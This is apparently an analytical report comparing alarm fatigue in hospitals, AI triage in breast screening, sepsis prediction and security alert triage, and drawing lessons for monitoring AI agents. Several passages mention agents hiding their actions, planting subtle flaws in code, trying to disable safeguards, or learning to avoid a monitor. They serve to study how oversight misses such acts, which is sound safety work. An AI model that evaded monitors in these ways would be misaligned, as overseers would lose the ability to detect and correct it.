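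Someone reviewing AI flags can make similar judgements if they know the agent's job and can open its transcript. But nurses can usually rely on another alarm if a patient gets worse, whereas an agent that has finished its task may never trigger another flag.

Attempts to measure fatigue directly have not resolved the question. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a 2025 survey of 70 German nurses, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue simply built up with exposure, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more of it. But the survey was small, and nurses who found the alarms unbearable may already have left or reduced their hours.

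### Drug alerts and reminders

Electronic health records also send doctors alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions and reminders about vaccines or tests. These resemble AI flags more closely than bedside alarms do, since they arrive as text and require a decision. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides are justified, because the doctor already knows about the interaction and has decided that the drug is worth the risk.

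Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for high override rates: that people have too much information to sort through (overload), and that the same alert loses its effect over time (desensitisation). They analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013.

The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders they had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, too few to show clear effects.

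The researchers found no sign of desensitisation. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. However, they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may occur with some alerts but not others.

These results point to the number of alerts per visit and their repetition, not to how busy a clinician is overall. But low acceptance could also cause the repetition. If a doctor ignores a vaccine reminder, it may return at the next visit, so clinicians who accept fewer reminders would receive more repeats. The researchers compared averages for each clinician and did not vary the repeats experimentally, so they could not rule this out.

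Timing may matter too, since most of these reminders appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment because they had opened the record for another reason. Some also said poor alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. A low fatigue score can therefore mean either that the alerts work well or that staff no longer rely on them.

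A 2026 review of medication alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a British study of nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and the study compared different nurses at one point in time, so it cannot show that more alerts caused these differences.

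### Deaths linked to alarms

In a case the press reported in 2010, a patient's heart rate fell and the monitor sounded several alarms before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote federal investigators, who concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

Lewandowska and colleagues cite a US count of 98 adverse events between January 2009 and June 2012 in which staff responded wrongly or too late to an alarm. Eighty of the patients died, about 23 a year. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2014.

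The true number is probably much higher, because the count includes only events that someone recognised and reported. The high proportion of deaths suggests that hospitals reported mainly the worst cases, since most delayed responses do not kill the patient. Calculating a miss rate would also require the total number of emergencies, which is missing here.

Some of the 80 patients might have died even with a prompt response. Investigators also have to judge after the fact whether a death was a case of alarm fatigue. A nurse who doesn't remember an alarm may have stopped noticing alarms, or may have been out of earshot or busy with another patient.

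### Attempts to reduce alarms

Hospitals have greatly reduced alarms with simple changes. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a review in which total alarms fell by between 18.5% and 89%. Short delays before notifying staff cut false alarms by 25% to 67%. Delays work because many alarms are brief. In Joshi's unit, waiting a further 15 seconds would have removed more than half of the low-oxygen alarms.

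Paine and colleagues found eight studies of such changes, and only five of them measured patient safety. The table shows five of the eight.

| Change | Design | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% | Randomised trial in a recovery room | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6%, compared with 2% |
| Disposable ECG wires | Trial that randomised groups | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals or failed leads | No adverse outcomes |
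| Wider limits and new priority levels | Before and after, heart unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Several changes together | Over time, children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed acute deterioration |
| New electrodes every day | Before and after, heart units | 46% fewer | Not measured |

In the recovery-room trial, the lower limit prevented most of the alarms but left more patients short of oxygen. An alarm at 90% may not need immediate action, but it gives the nurse time to act before the level falls further. The trial's data also suggested that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by a similar amount, but sudden, severe drops would have been detected later. Better wires and electrodes avoid this trade-off because they improve the signal, which raises d′, whereas a wider limit only moves the criterion.

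The other favourable results are weaker than they look because emergencies are so rare that a short study can easily miss an increase in harm. Drew found only six patients with sustained ventricular tachycardia in a month across 77 beds. If a filter had a 10% chance of hiding each of these emergencies, it would still have a 53% chance of hiding none and appearing safe. A developer that tests a new triage filter on a month of ordinary traffic could miss an increase in harm for the same reason.

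Another study in the review continuously monitored the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward, using wider alarm limits and alarm delays. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by almost half. This suggests that a monitor with few alarms can help, but the benefit may have come from monitoring more patients rather than from sparing nurses unnecessary alarms.

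None of the eight studies isolated the effect of removing duplicate alarms. Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeated alerts about the same patient, and Drew and colleagues propose sounding an alarm for one common irregular heart rhythm only when it starts or stops. Both ideas seem safer than raising the alarm threshold because staff would still get the first warning. They could fail if staff were too busy to act on that warning.

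Staff also filter alarms themselves when hospitals do not. Nurses told Lu and colleagues that they widened the alarm limits for stable patients as they gained experience. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable devices. In some of these studies, staff ignored alarms or deliberately turned them off. If a hospital chooses not to filter alarms, its staff may therefore filter them informally, in ways that nobody has tested.

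It is still uncertain whether staff respond better when there are fewer alarms. Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue. They want to train AI models to recognise such alarms, which requires millions of labelled examples. They therefore wrote rules for labelling each alarm from hospital records. An alarm counts as actionable if staff increased the patient's breathing support or changed certain drugs soon afterwards.

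This is much faster than asking doctors to judge every alarm, but the labels can repeat staff's past mistakes. If staff ignored an alarm during a real emergency, the rules would probably label it non-actionable, and a model trained on those labels could learn to hide similar alarms. Software that learns which drug alerts a doctor usually overrides has the same risk, as would an AI triage filter trained on the flags that reviewers dismissed. Bonafide's team avoided this problem by having physicians check the alarms on video, including those that staff had missed, but Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $300 per hour of such video.

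## Clinical studies in which AI decides what clinicians examine

Studies of bedside alarms seldom show how many real emergencies filtering suppressed. Breast screening is a better test of triage because a dangerous tumour that screening misses usually grows until someone finds it another way. In some programmes, an AI system now scores each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) before any radiologist sees it, and the score determines how much human attention the image gets.

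### The MASAI trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could pick out the exams that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial AI system triaged exams by giving each a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Exams the software failed to score went to two readers as usual. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but were told to finish reading the images before turning on the AI's marks around suspicious areas.

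The table combines these results with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) and the interval-cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening exam and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

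| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, did 44% fewer readings and recalled only seven more women who turned out to be healthy. They also often overruled the AI, recalling 39% of the women in its top risk group (roughly 1% of exams), although they were told to recall all of them unless the finding was obviously false.

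The trial tested several changes at once, so it can't show that triage itself led readers to the extra cancers. The marks on the images may have led them to most of those cancers. The risk scores may have helped too, because Hernström and colleagues wanted them to change how readers judged borderline images. A reader who knows an exam's risk group can adjust their threshold for suspicion to how common cancer is in that group.

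Radiologists with AI support had a higher overall detection rate, but they found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, though a higher overall rate can hide a loss like this.

### What interval cancers reveal

A woman with an interval cancer typically notices a lump, sees a doctor and is diagnosed independently of her screening result. The cancer registry records the cancer whatever score the AI gave her mammogram. A screening team that studied only the cases in its own queue would not have known about any of the 175 interval cancers in MASAI.

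These interval cancers make it possible to calculate the detection rates in the table. With AI support, screening found 338 of 420 known cancers, or 80.5%. Without the 82 interval cancers, the rate would have been 100% regardless of how many cancers screening missed.

The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the interval-cancer rate by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The group screened with AI support also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, although Gommers and colleagues present those differences as descriptive only.

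Interval cancers don't include every cancer that screening missed. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the known totals are 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Some of the difference of 65 is probably due to cancers in the standard group that screening missed and that grew too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. If that group also had 420 cancers, its two readers found 62% of them, not 74%. Chance may explain part of the gap, and some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have made anyone ill.

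Some interval cancers were not visible at the earlier screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into those that showed no cancer, those with minimal signs and those showing a cancer that the original readers should have caught. The count of interval cancers is therefore better for comparing two ways of reading mammograms than for judging either one alone.

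*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compares two versions of an AI system. The older version, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 94%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A test limited to cancers that radiologists had already found would have shown a clear improvement and missed the lack of progress on interval cancers. A developer that tests a new triage filter only on misconduct its reviewers have already found could make the same mistake.

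### Removing "normal" images from human view

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram. In a more radical design, the AI classifies low-risk exams as normal and no one reads them.

An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, used 2,652 exams from nine earlier experiments, 653 of them with cancer, to estimate how many cancers would be missed if clinicians did not read the exams that an AI scored lowest. Discarding every exam that scored 5 or less would have cut the number of exams to read by 47% and lost 7% of the true positives. Discarding only those that scored 1 or 2 would have cut it by 17% and lost 1%. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, a 7% loss is about 42 cancers in every 100,000 exams. The researchers could count the missed cancers because they already knew which exams showed cancer, but cancers chosen for experiments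 may be easier or harder to see than those in ordinary screening.

In other studies, researchers treated the radiologists' findings as correct. Ridley reports in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* on a Swedish simulation with more than 7,000 women, in which AI could have cleared over 60% of exams without missing any cancer found at screening. A cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed would not have counted against the AI.

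A simulation can also show zero misses by luck. AuntMinnie's *AI can safely reduce breast imaging workload as third reader* describes a study in which AI put about two-thirds of exams in its low-risk group, including one of the 53 cancers found at screening. That is about 2%, but with so few cancers the true rate could be as high as 10%. The researchers proposed a single reading for low-risk exams, and the single reader found that cancer. If the AI had removed the exam, nobody would have found the cancer until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

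The largest of these evaluations is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain. Each of 31,301 women's exams went through two processes in parallel, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. In one process, two radiologists read every exam. In the other, the AI cleared the low-risk exams and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 exams, which reduced the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768.

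Standard reading found 198 cancers. The AI process found 15% more, or roughly 30, but also recalled nearly 15% more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI process can find more cancers overall and still miss some that standard reading caught, if the AI clears those exams but helps radiologists find an even larger number of additional cancers in the others. The parallel standard reading would reveal these misses. A hospital that adopted the AI process would no longer have that parallel reading, and would have to wait for interval cancers to learn what the AI had cleared by mistake.

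Regulators have accepted autonomous AI in another kind of screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a system that tests people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial with 900 people, it missed about 13% of cases and wrongly flagged about 9% of people without the eye disease, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. Missing that many cases may be acceptable if the disease develops slowly and patients return for regular tests.

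### How clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

If triage replaces two readers with one, more depends on whether that reader notices the AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and asked them to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale. The supposed AI ratings were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

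| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The comparison is between images with correct and incorrect suggestions, so without unaided readings of the same images, it is unclear how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

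A smaller experiment suggests that experience can protect people from some false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

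The AI's missed detections may be more dangerous than its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again at least six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21%. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze about 5% less often, and for about 5% less time, on cases with a missed cancer. Because these changes were small, the readers may have seen many of the tumours and decided they were harmless.

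The experiment included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so the overall effect there could differ. Suppose an AI flags 90% of cancers, and the lack of a flag cuts detection of the other 10% from 71% to 39%. Readers then miss another 3.2% of all cancers, which AI support offsets if it raises detection of the flagged cancers by 3.6 percentage points. This would reconcile the experiment with MASAI, where screening with AI support found more cancers overall. The cancers that readers miss because the AI didn't flag them would still be the ones it is worst at detecting. In AI oversight, the equivalent misses could include sessions in which an agent hid what it was doing.

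### Doctors misled by a language model

Reviewers of AI agents judge written accounts, so a trial with language models is closer to their work. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Every doctor could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

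*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in half of the cases. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Because this averages over all the cases, the drop on those with errors may have been about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, though they were free to ignore them.

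The training did not prevent these errors, though it may have reduced them. The trial can't show whether it did, because all the doctors were trained. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none.

Doctors can also benefit too little from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The two trials are compatible if doctors can't reliably tell good advice from bad. Sánchez suggests this is because checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image at a glance. Checking an AI-written summary of an agent's session is more like checking a written diagnosis.

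Replacing the AI's opinion with a colleague's might not help much. In another experiment in the same review, doctors received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and it misled them about equally. A second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's conclusion before the transcript may be misled as easily as one who reads an AI's conclusion first.

### The Epic sepsis model

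Unlike mammography AI, the Epic Sepsis Model came into wide use in hospitals without going through trials first. The model scores patients on their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can act early. The software company Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a false-alarm rate of 17%, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. In every 1,000 stays, it would flag about 181 patients (18%), including 23 of the 70 with sepsis and 158 without it.

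Individual doctors and nurses could hardly have noticed a pattern of missed cases, because they see alerts one patient at a time and each patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks like an exception.

The gap between the two sets of results came partly from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. The original model also used antibiotic prescriptions as a warning sign. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some of the model's alerts would have told staff what they already knew.

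Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the original at all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different mix of missed cases and false alarms.

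The measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions, because the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis, but only about 4% of individual predictions above the threshold were correct, or one for every 24 false ones. If a hospital bought the software based on the patient-level figure, its nurses would receive more false alerts for each correct one than the hospital expected.

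Even the new version's detection rate depends partly on how researchers counted cases. The model can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis by the end of that hour. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as misses, the detection rate at the University of Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%, although staff may have recognised many of them without the model.

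The definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counted as not having it, and the model was scored as correct if it raised no alert. An alert that prompted a doctor to order those tests and drugs could also make the patient more likely to count as a true case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, though they found no sign that the new version had changed how often patients met the definition.

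### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

The MASAI researchers knew beforehand roughly how common breast cancer was, so they could calculate that they needed about 100,000 women. The AI's maker had also calibrated the scores so that each would cover about a tenth of exams. AI developers don't know how common sabotage or even careless damage is, and a new model can suddenly change the rate.

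In most cases that matter, it eventually becomes clear whether a mammogram was read correctly. Developers can similarly learn what a monitor missed when an agent causes damage that people notice. The owner of a deleted experiment will complain whether or not the monitor flagged the session, so the complaint can reveal a miss, as an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) does. But a subtle flaw that an agent deliberately planted in a codebase might never produce a complaint. Developers therefore have no natural equivalent of the cancer registry for concealed harm, and a low number of known misses is weak evidence that the monitor missed little.

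Thresholds can fail to transfer even in a fairly stable task like cancer screening, where tumours don't adapt to evade the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services, then ran it alongside live screening at 12 sites. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the thresholds needed recalibrating. AI developers replace their agents every few months and give them new tools and tasks, so a monitor's threshold probably goes out of date much faster. An agent learning to avoid the monitor would be a bigger change than a difference between X-ray machines.

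The condition that AI oversight meets least is that a human reads every case. MASAI saved labour by removing the second reader from most exams, but the first reader could still catch what the AI had scored too low. In AI oversight, few flags reach a person, and nobody routinely reads the sessions that raised no flag. AITIC is a closer comparison, but its AI process still sent 36% of exams to two radiologists, and the researchers could check its handling of the rest against a full human reading.

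## Alert triage in security operations centers

In a security operations center (SOC), as in AI oversight, nobody reads every case. Detection rules scan records of activity on an organisation's computers and network, and raise an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. Analysts see only the alerts, or only those that later filters let through. A break-in can therefore stay hidden for a long time if it raises no alert or if somebody closes the alert by mistake. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites an average of 241 days to find and contain a breach, a figure from a report by IBM, which sells security services.

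### How an analyst closes or escalates an alert

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) draws on researchers' work as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, where students did the first-line work. An analyst claims an alert from the queue and checks which machines it concerns and when the activity happened. The analyst then looks up the outside address in public databases of malicious sites, searches the logs for related activity and writes up the findings. The analyst either closes the alert as a false positive or escalates it to a second-line analyst, who has more experience and wider access to the systems. When the researchers timed themselves on eight alerts, each alert took between nine and 18 minutes by hand.

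In the terms used for AI oversight, the detection rules are the monitor and the first-line analyst acts as a triage filter. If that analyst closes an alert about a real attack, the alert may never be reviewed again.

### Three attacks in 14 million alerts

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois has a nine-person SOC that protects more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts that the SOC's network-monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with the SOC's forensic reports on 11 successful attacks in those years.

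Ndichu and colleagues, citing this study, report that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large operation came from true attacks over 578 days between December 2020 and July 2022.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

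About one alert in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack. A daily rate would be misleading because all 1,114 of these alerts came from three attacks that each lasted a day. One attack raised 1,101 alerts, another raised 12 and the third raised one. On the other 575 days, no alert is known to have belonged to a successful attack.

The precision of the alerts also depends on what counts as harmful. If failed attempts count, precision rises from 0.01% to about 27%. A SOC has good reason to ignore most failed attempts, since strangers scan its network all day and a router can block the scans automatically. An AI developer has less reason to ignore them. If one of its own agents tries and fails to disable a safeguard, the attempt is evidence about a model that the developer will run again.

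The center's router automatically blocked the addresses behind 45% of the alerts, which left 13,764 alerts a day. At one minute each, these would take 229 hours a day to read, so nine people could not have read every one.

Alerts from the monitoring tool led the SOC to seven of the 11 attacks. In the other four, intruders used stolen accounts, and some did little on the network beyond taking a few documents or sending a few phishing emails. Account owners noticed two of these four attacks, and other people or tools found the rest. The 64% detection rate applies to one tool and counts only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts of unknown cause, almost a quarter of the total, could include attacks that the SOC missed.

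In one of the detected attacks, an intruder got into a database server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021 through an account with no password. No alert came before or during the break-in. The first came two minutes later, when the intruder began using the server to scan other machines, and about 1,100 more followed. If the intruder had stayed quiet after getting in, the network alerts might never have revealed the break-in. An analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. The delay fits a pattern in the center's records. More attacks began outside working hours, but staff discovered most of them during the working day, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning.

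The center also lost information by shortening its queue. When one address scanned 200 machines, the monitoring tool merged the alerts into one summary that left out the list of machines. To identify the targets, the researchers had to go back to the raw connection logs, which the center keeps for only two years. An AI-written summary of an agent's session could cause the same problem if the developer deleted the full transcript before anyone knew which details mattered.

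### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Security researchers often describe SOC alerts as almost entirely false. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from a lead analyst's estimate rather than a measurement. The analyst was one of 21 practitioners interviewed at seven SOCs. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one reported that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another reported 50 in every 200.

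The interviews also showed that most of these "false positives", like many hospital alarms, were accurate but needed no action. One analyst called them benign triggers, because the rule had correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation. For example, some companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, which set off correct alerts about known weaknesses. Another customer sold a "drop table", which the analyst took to be a fold-down side table. Every order set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off without also losing alerts about real attacks of that kind.

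The table from the supercomputing center supports this account. At least 49% of the center's alerts were benign triggers, counting only those for which the researchers had clear evidence. Finding that evidence took a lot of work, because the explanation was often something a person knew but had not written down. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. One of Alahmadi's interviewees described a similar case in which analysts investigated a large volume of strange traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool.

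A more accurate detector would not remove alerts about approved activity, because the detector already identifies the activity correctly but has no information about the approval. An AI triage filter that reads only the flagged passage lacks this information too. Access to the user's request or to a record of approved work could provide it.

Analysts were much less sure about what their tools missed than about false alarms. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether the tools frequently failed to detect events, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The sample is small and came through managers, but this is what one would expect if analysts see false alarms all day and seldom learn about missed events.

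### The Target breach

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a detection tool that Target had bought for $1.6 million a few months earlier found the software and raised an alarm. Staff at the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a second SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

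This failure occurred at the last stage, when the people who received the alarm did not recognise its importance. The detector and the first-line team had both done their jobs, and each would have passed a test on its own. A better detector or a more careful first-line team would therefore not have prevented the failure.

It is less certain why the team didn't act on the alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of it. They note that many SOCs disable automatic responses because false positives are frequent and they fear disrupting the business. That explanation fits the cry-wolf effect, but the outcome would have been the same if the team had been overloaded and never properly examined the alarm. The important alarm is also easier to identify after a breach than among the others that arrived that day.

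### Filters that learn from analysts' decisions

Machine-learning triage uses past alerts to rank new alerts or predict which ones analysts can safely ignore. Banstola and colleagues describe AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and suppresses alerts it predicts are benign. It reduced the workload in a real SOC by more than 60%. According to *CORTEX*, systems of this kind also have low reported miss rates.

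To compare such filters, Ndichu and colleagues recommend fixing the miss rate and measuring how much each filter shortens the queue. They also recommend training on older alerts and testing on newer ones, because a filter in use will always face alerts that came after its training data. For systems that rank alerts, they suggest a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which gives more credit for important alerts near the top of the list. It starts from the sum

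DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where gᵢ is the importance of the alert in position i, and the sum covers only the first k positions. Dividing by the highest possible sum gives a score between zero and one. The value of k should match the number of alerts that analysts can read in a day. If only one alert matters and analysts can read 50, the score is 1 when that alert comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.18 when it comes fiftieth. In fifty-first place it scores zero, which correctly treats an alert that nobody will reach as a miss.

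A very low miss rate can be misleading if it counts alerts instead of attacks. The supercomputing center's three attacks raised 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. A filter that dropped the 13 alerts from the two smaller attacks would have a miss rate of 1.2%, yet it would hide two of the three attacks. A filter that dropped all 1,069 alerts about one kind of login attempt would have a miss rate of 96% but hide none of the attacks, because the largest one also raised 32 other alerts. Developers of AI monitors also have to choose whether to count flags or incidents, since a runaway agent may raise hundreds of flags while a careful act of sabotage raises one.

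Counting attacks instead leaves very few cases to test on. Even if a filter had kept at least one alert from each of the 11 attacks the center recorded in four years, its true miss rate could be as high as 24%, using a 95% confidence limit. A vendor or developer that reports a miss rate well below 1% must therefore be counting something more common than successful attacks, or relying on simulated attacks.

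A filter trained on analysts' decisions can also inherit their mistakes, as with labels taken from hospital records. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 SOC employees judged real alarms from their own center and were right 83% of the time. A filter that copied such decisions perfectly would also be right 83% of the time, but it would get a perfect score on a test that used the same decisions as its answer key.

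Analysts' random mistakes do less damage to a filter trained on their decisions than consistent ones. If tired analysts sometimes close a dangerous kind of alert that they usually escalate, a filter trained on many examples may learn the usual decision and become more reliable than the analysts. But suppose analysts always close alerts about a machine they believe is a test scanner, and an attacker takes it over. The filter then learns from every example to close those alerts, and once analysts stop seeing them, nothing corrects the mistake.

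Analysts' decisions also reflect their incentives. Several of Alahmadi's interviewees said that analysts who serve outside customers feel pressure to report anything suspicious, because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. Other SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close. A filter trained on the first group's decisions would probably escalate more alerts than one trained on the second's, even if both groups were equally good at recognising attacks. If an AI developer trained a filter on its reviewers' decisions, the filter would likewise reproduce the behaviour the company had rewarded.

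### Language models as first-line analysts

A language model can search the logs before it decides, whereas most earlier systems follow a fixed procedure. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. An agent could search the records surrounding each alert and then had to dismiss or escalate the alert. The agents organised their investigations differently, but all ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is now well behind the best ones.

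| Design | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|
| A few searches, then a verdict | 91 |
| Each result guides the next search | 116 |
| Majority vote of three such investigations | 122 |
| Agent reviews and revises its own verdict | 115 |
| Agent writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 |
| AIDA, the researchers' own design | 7 |

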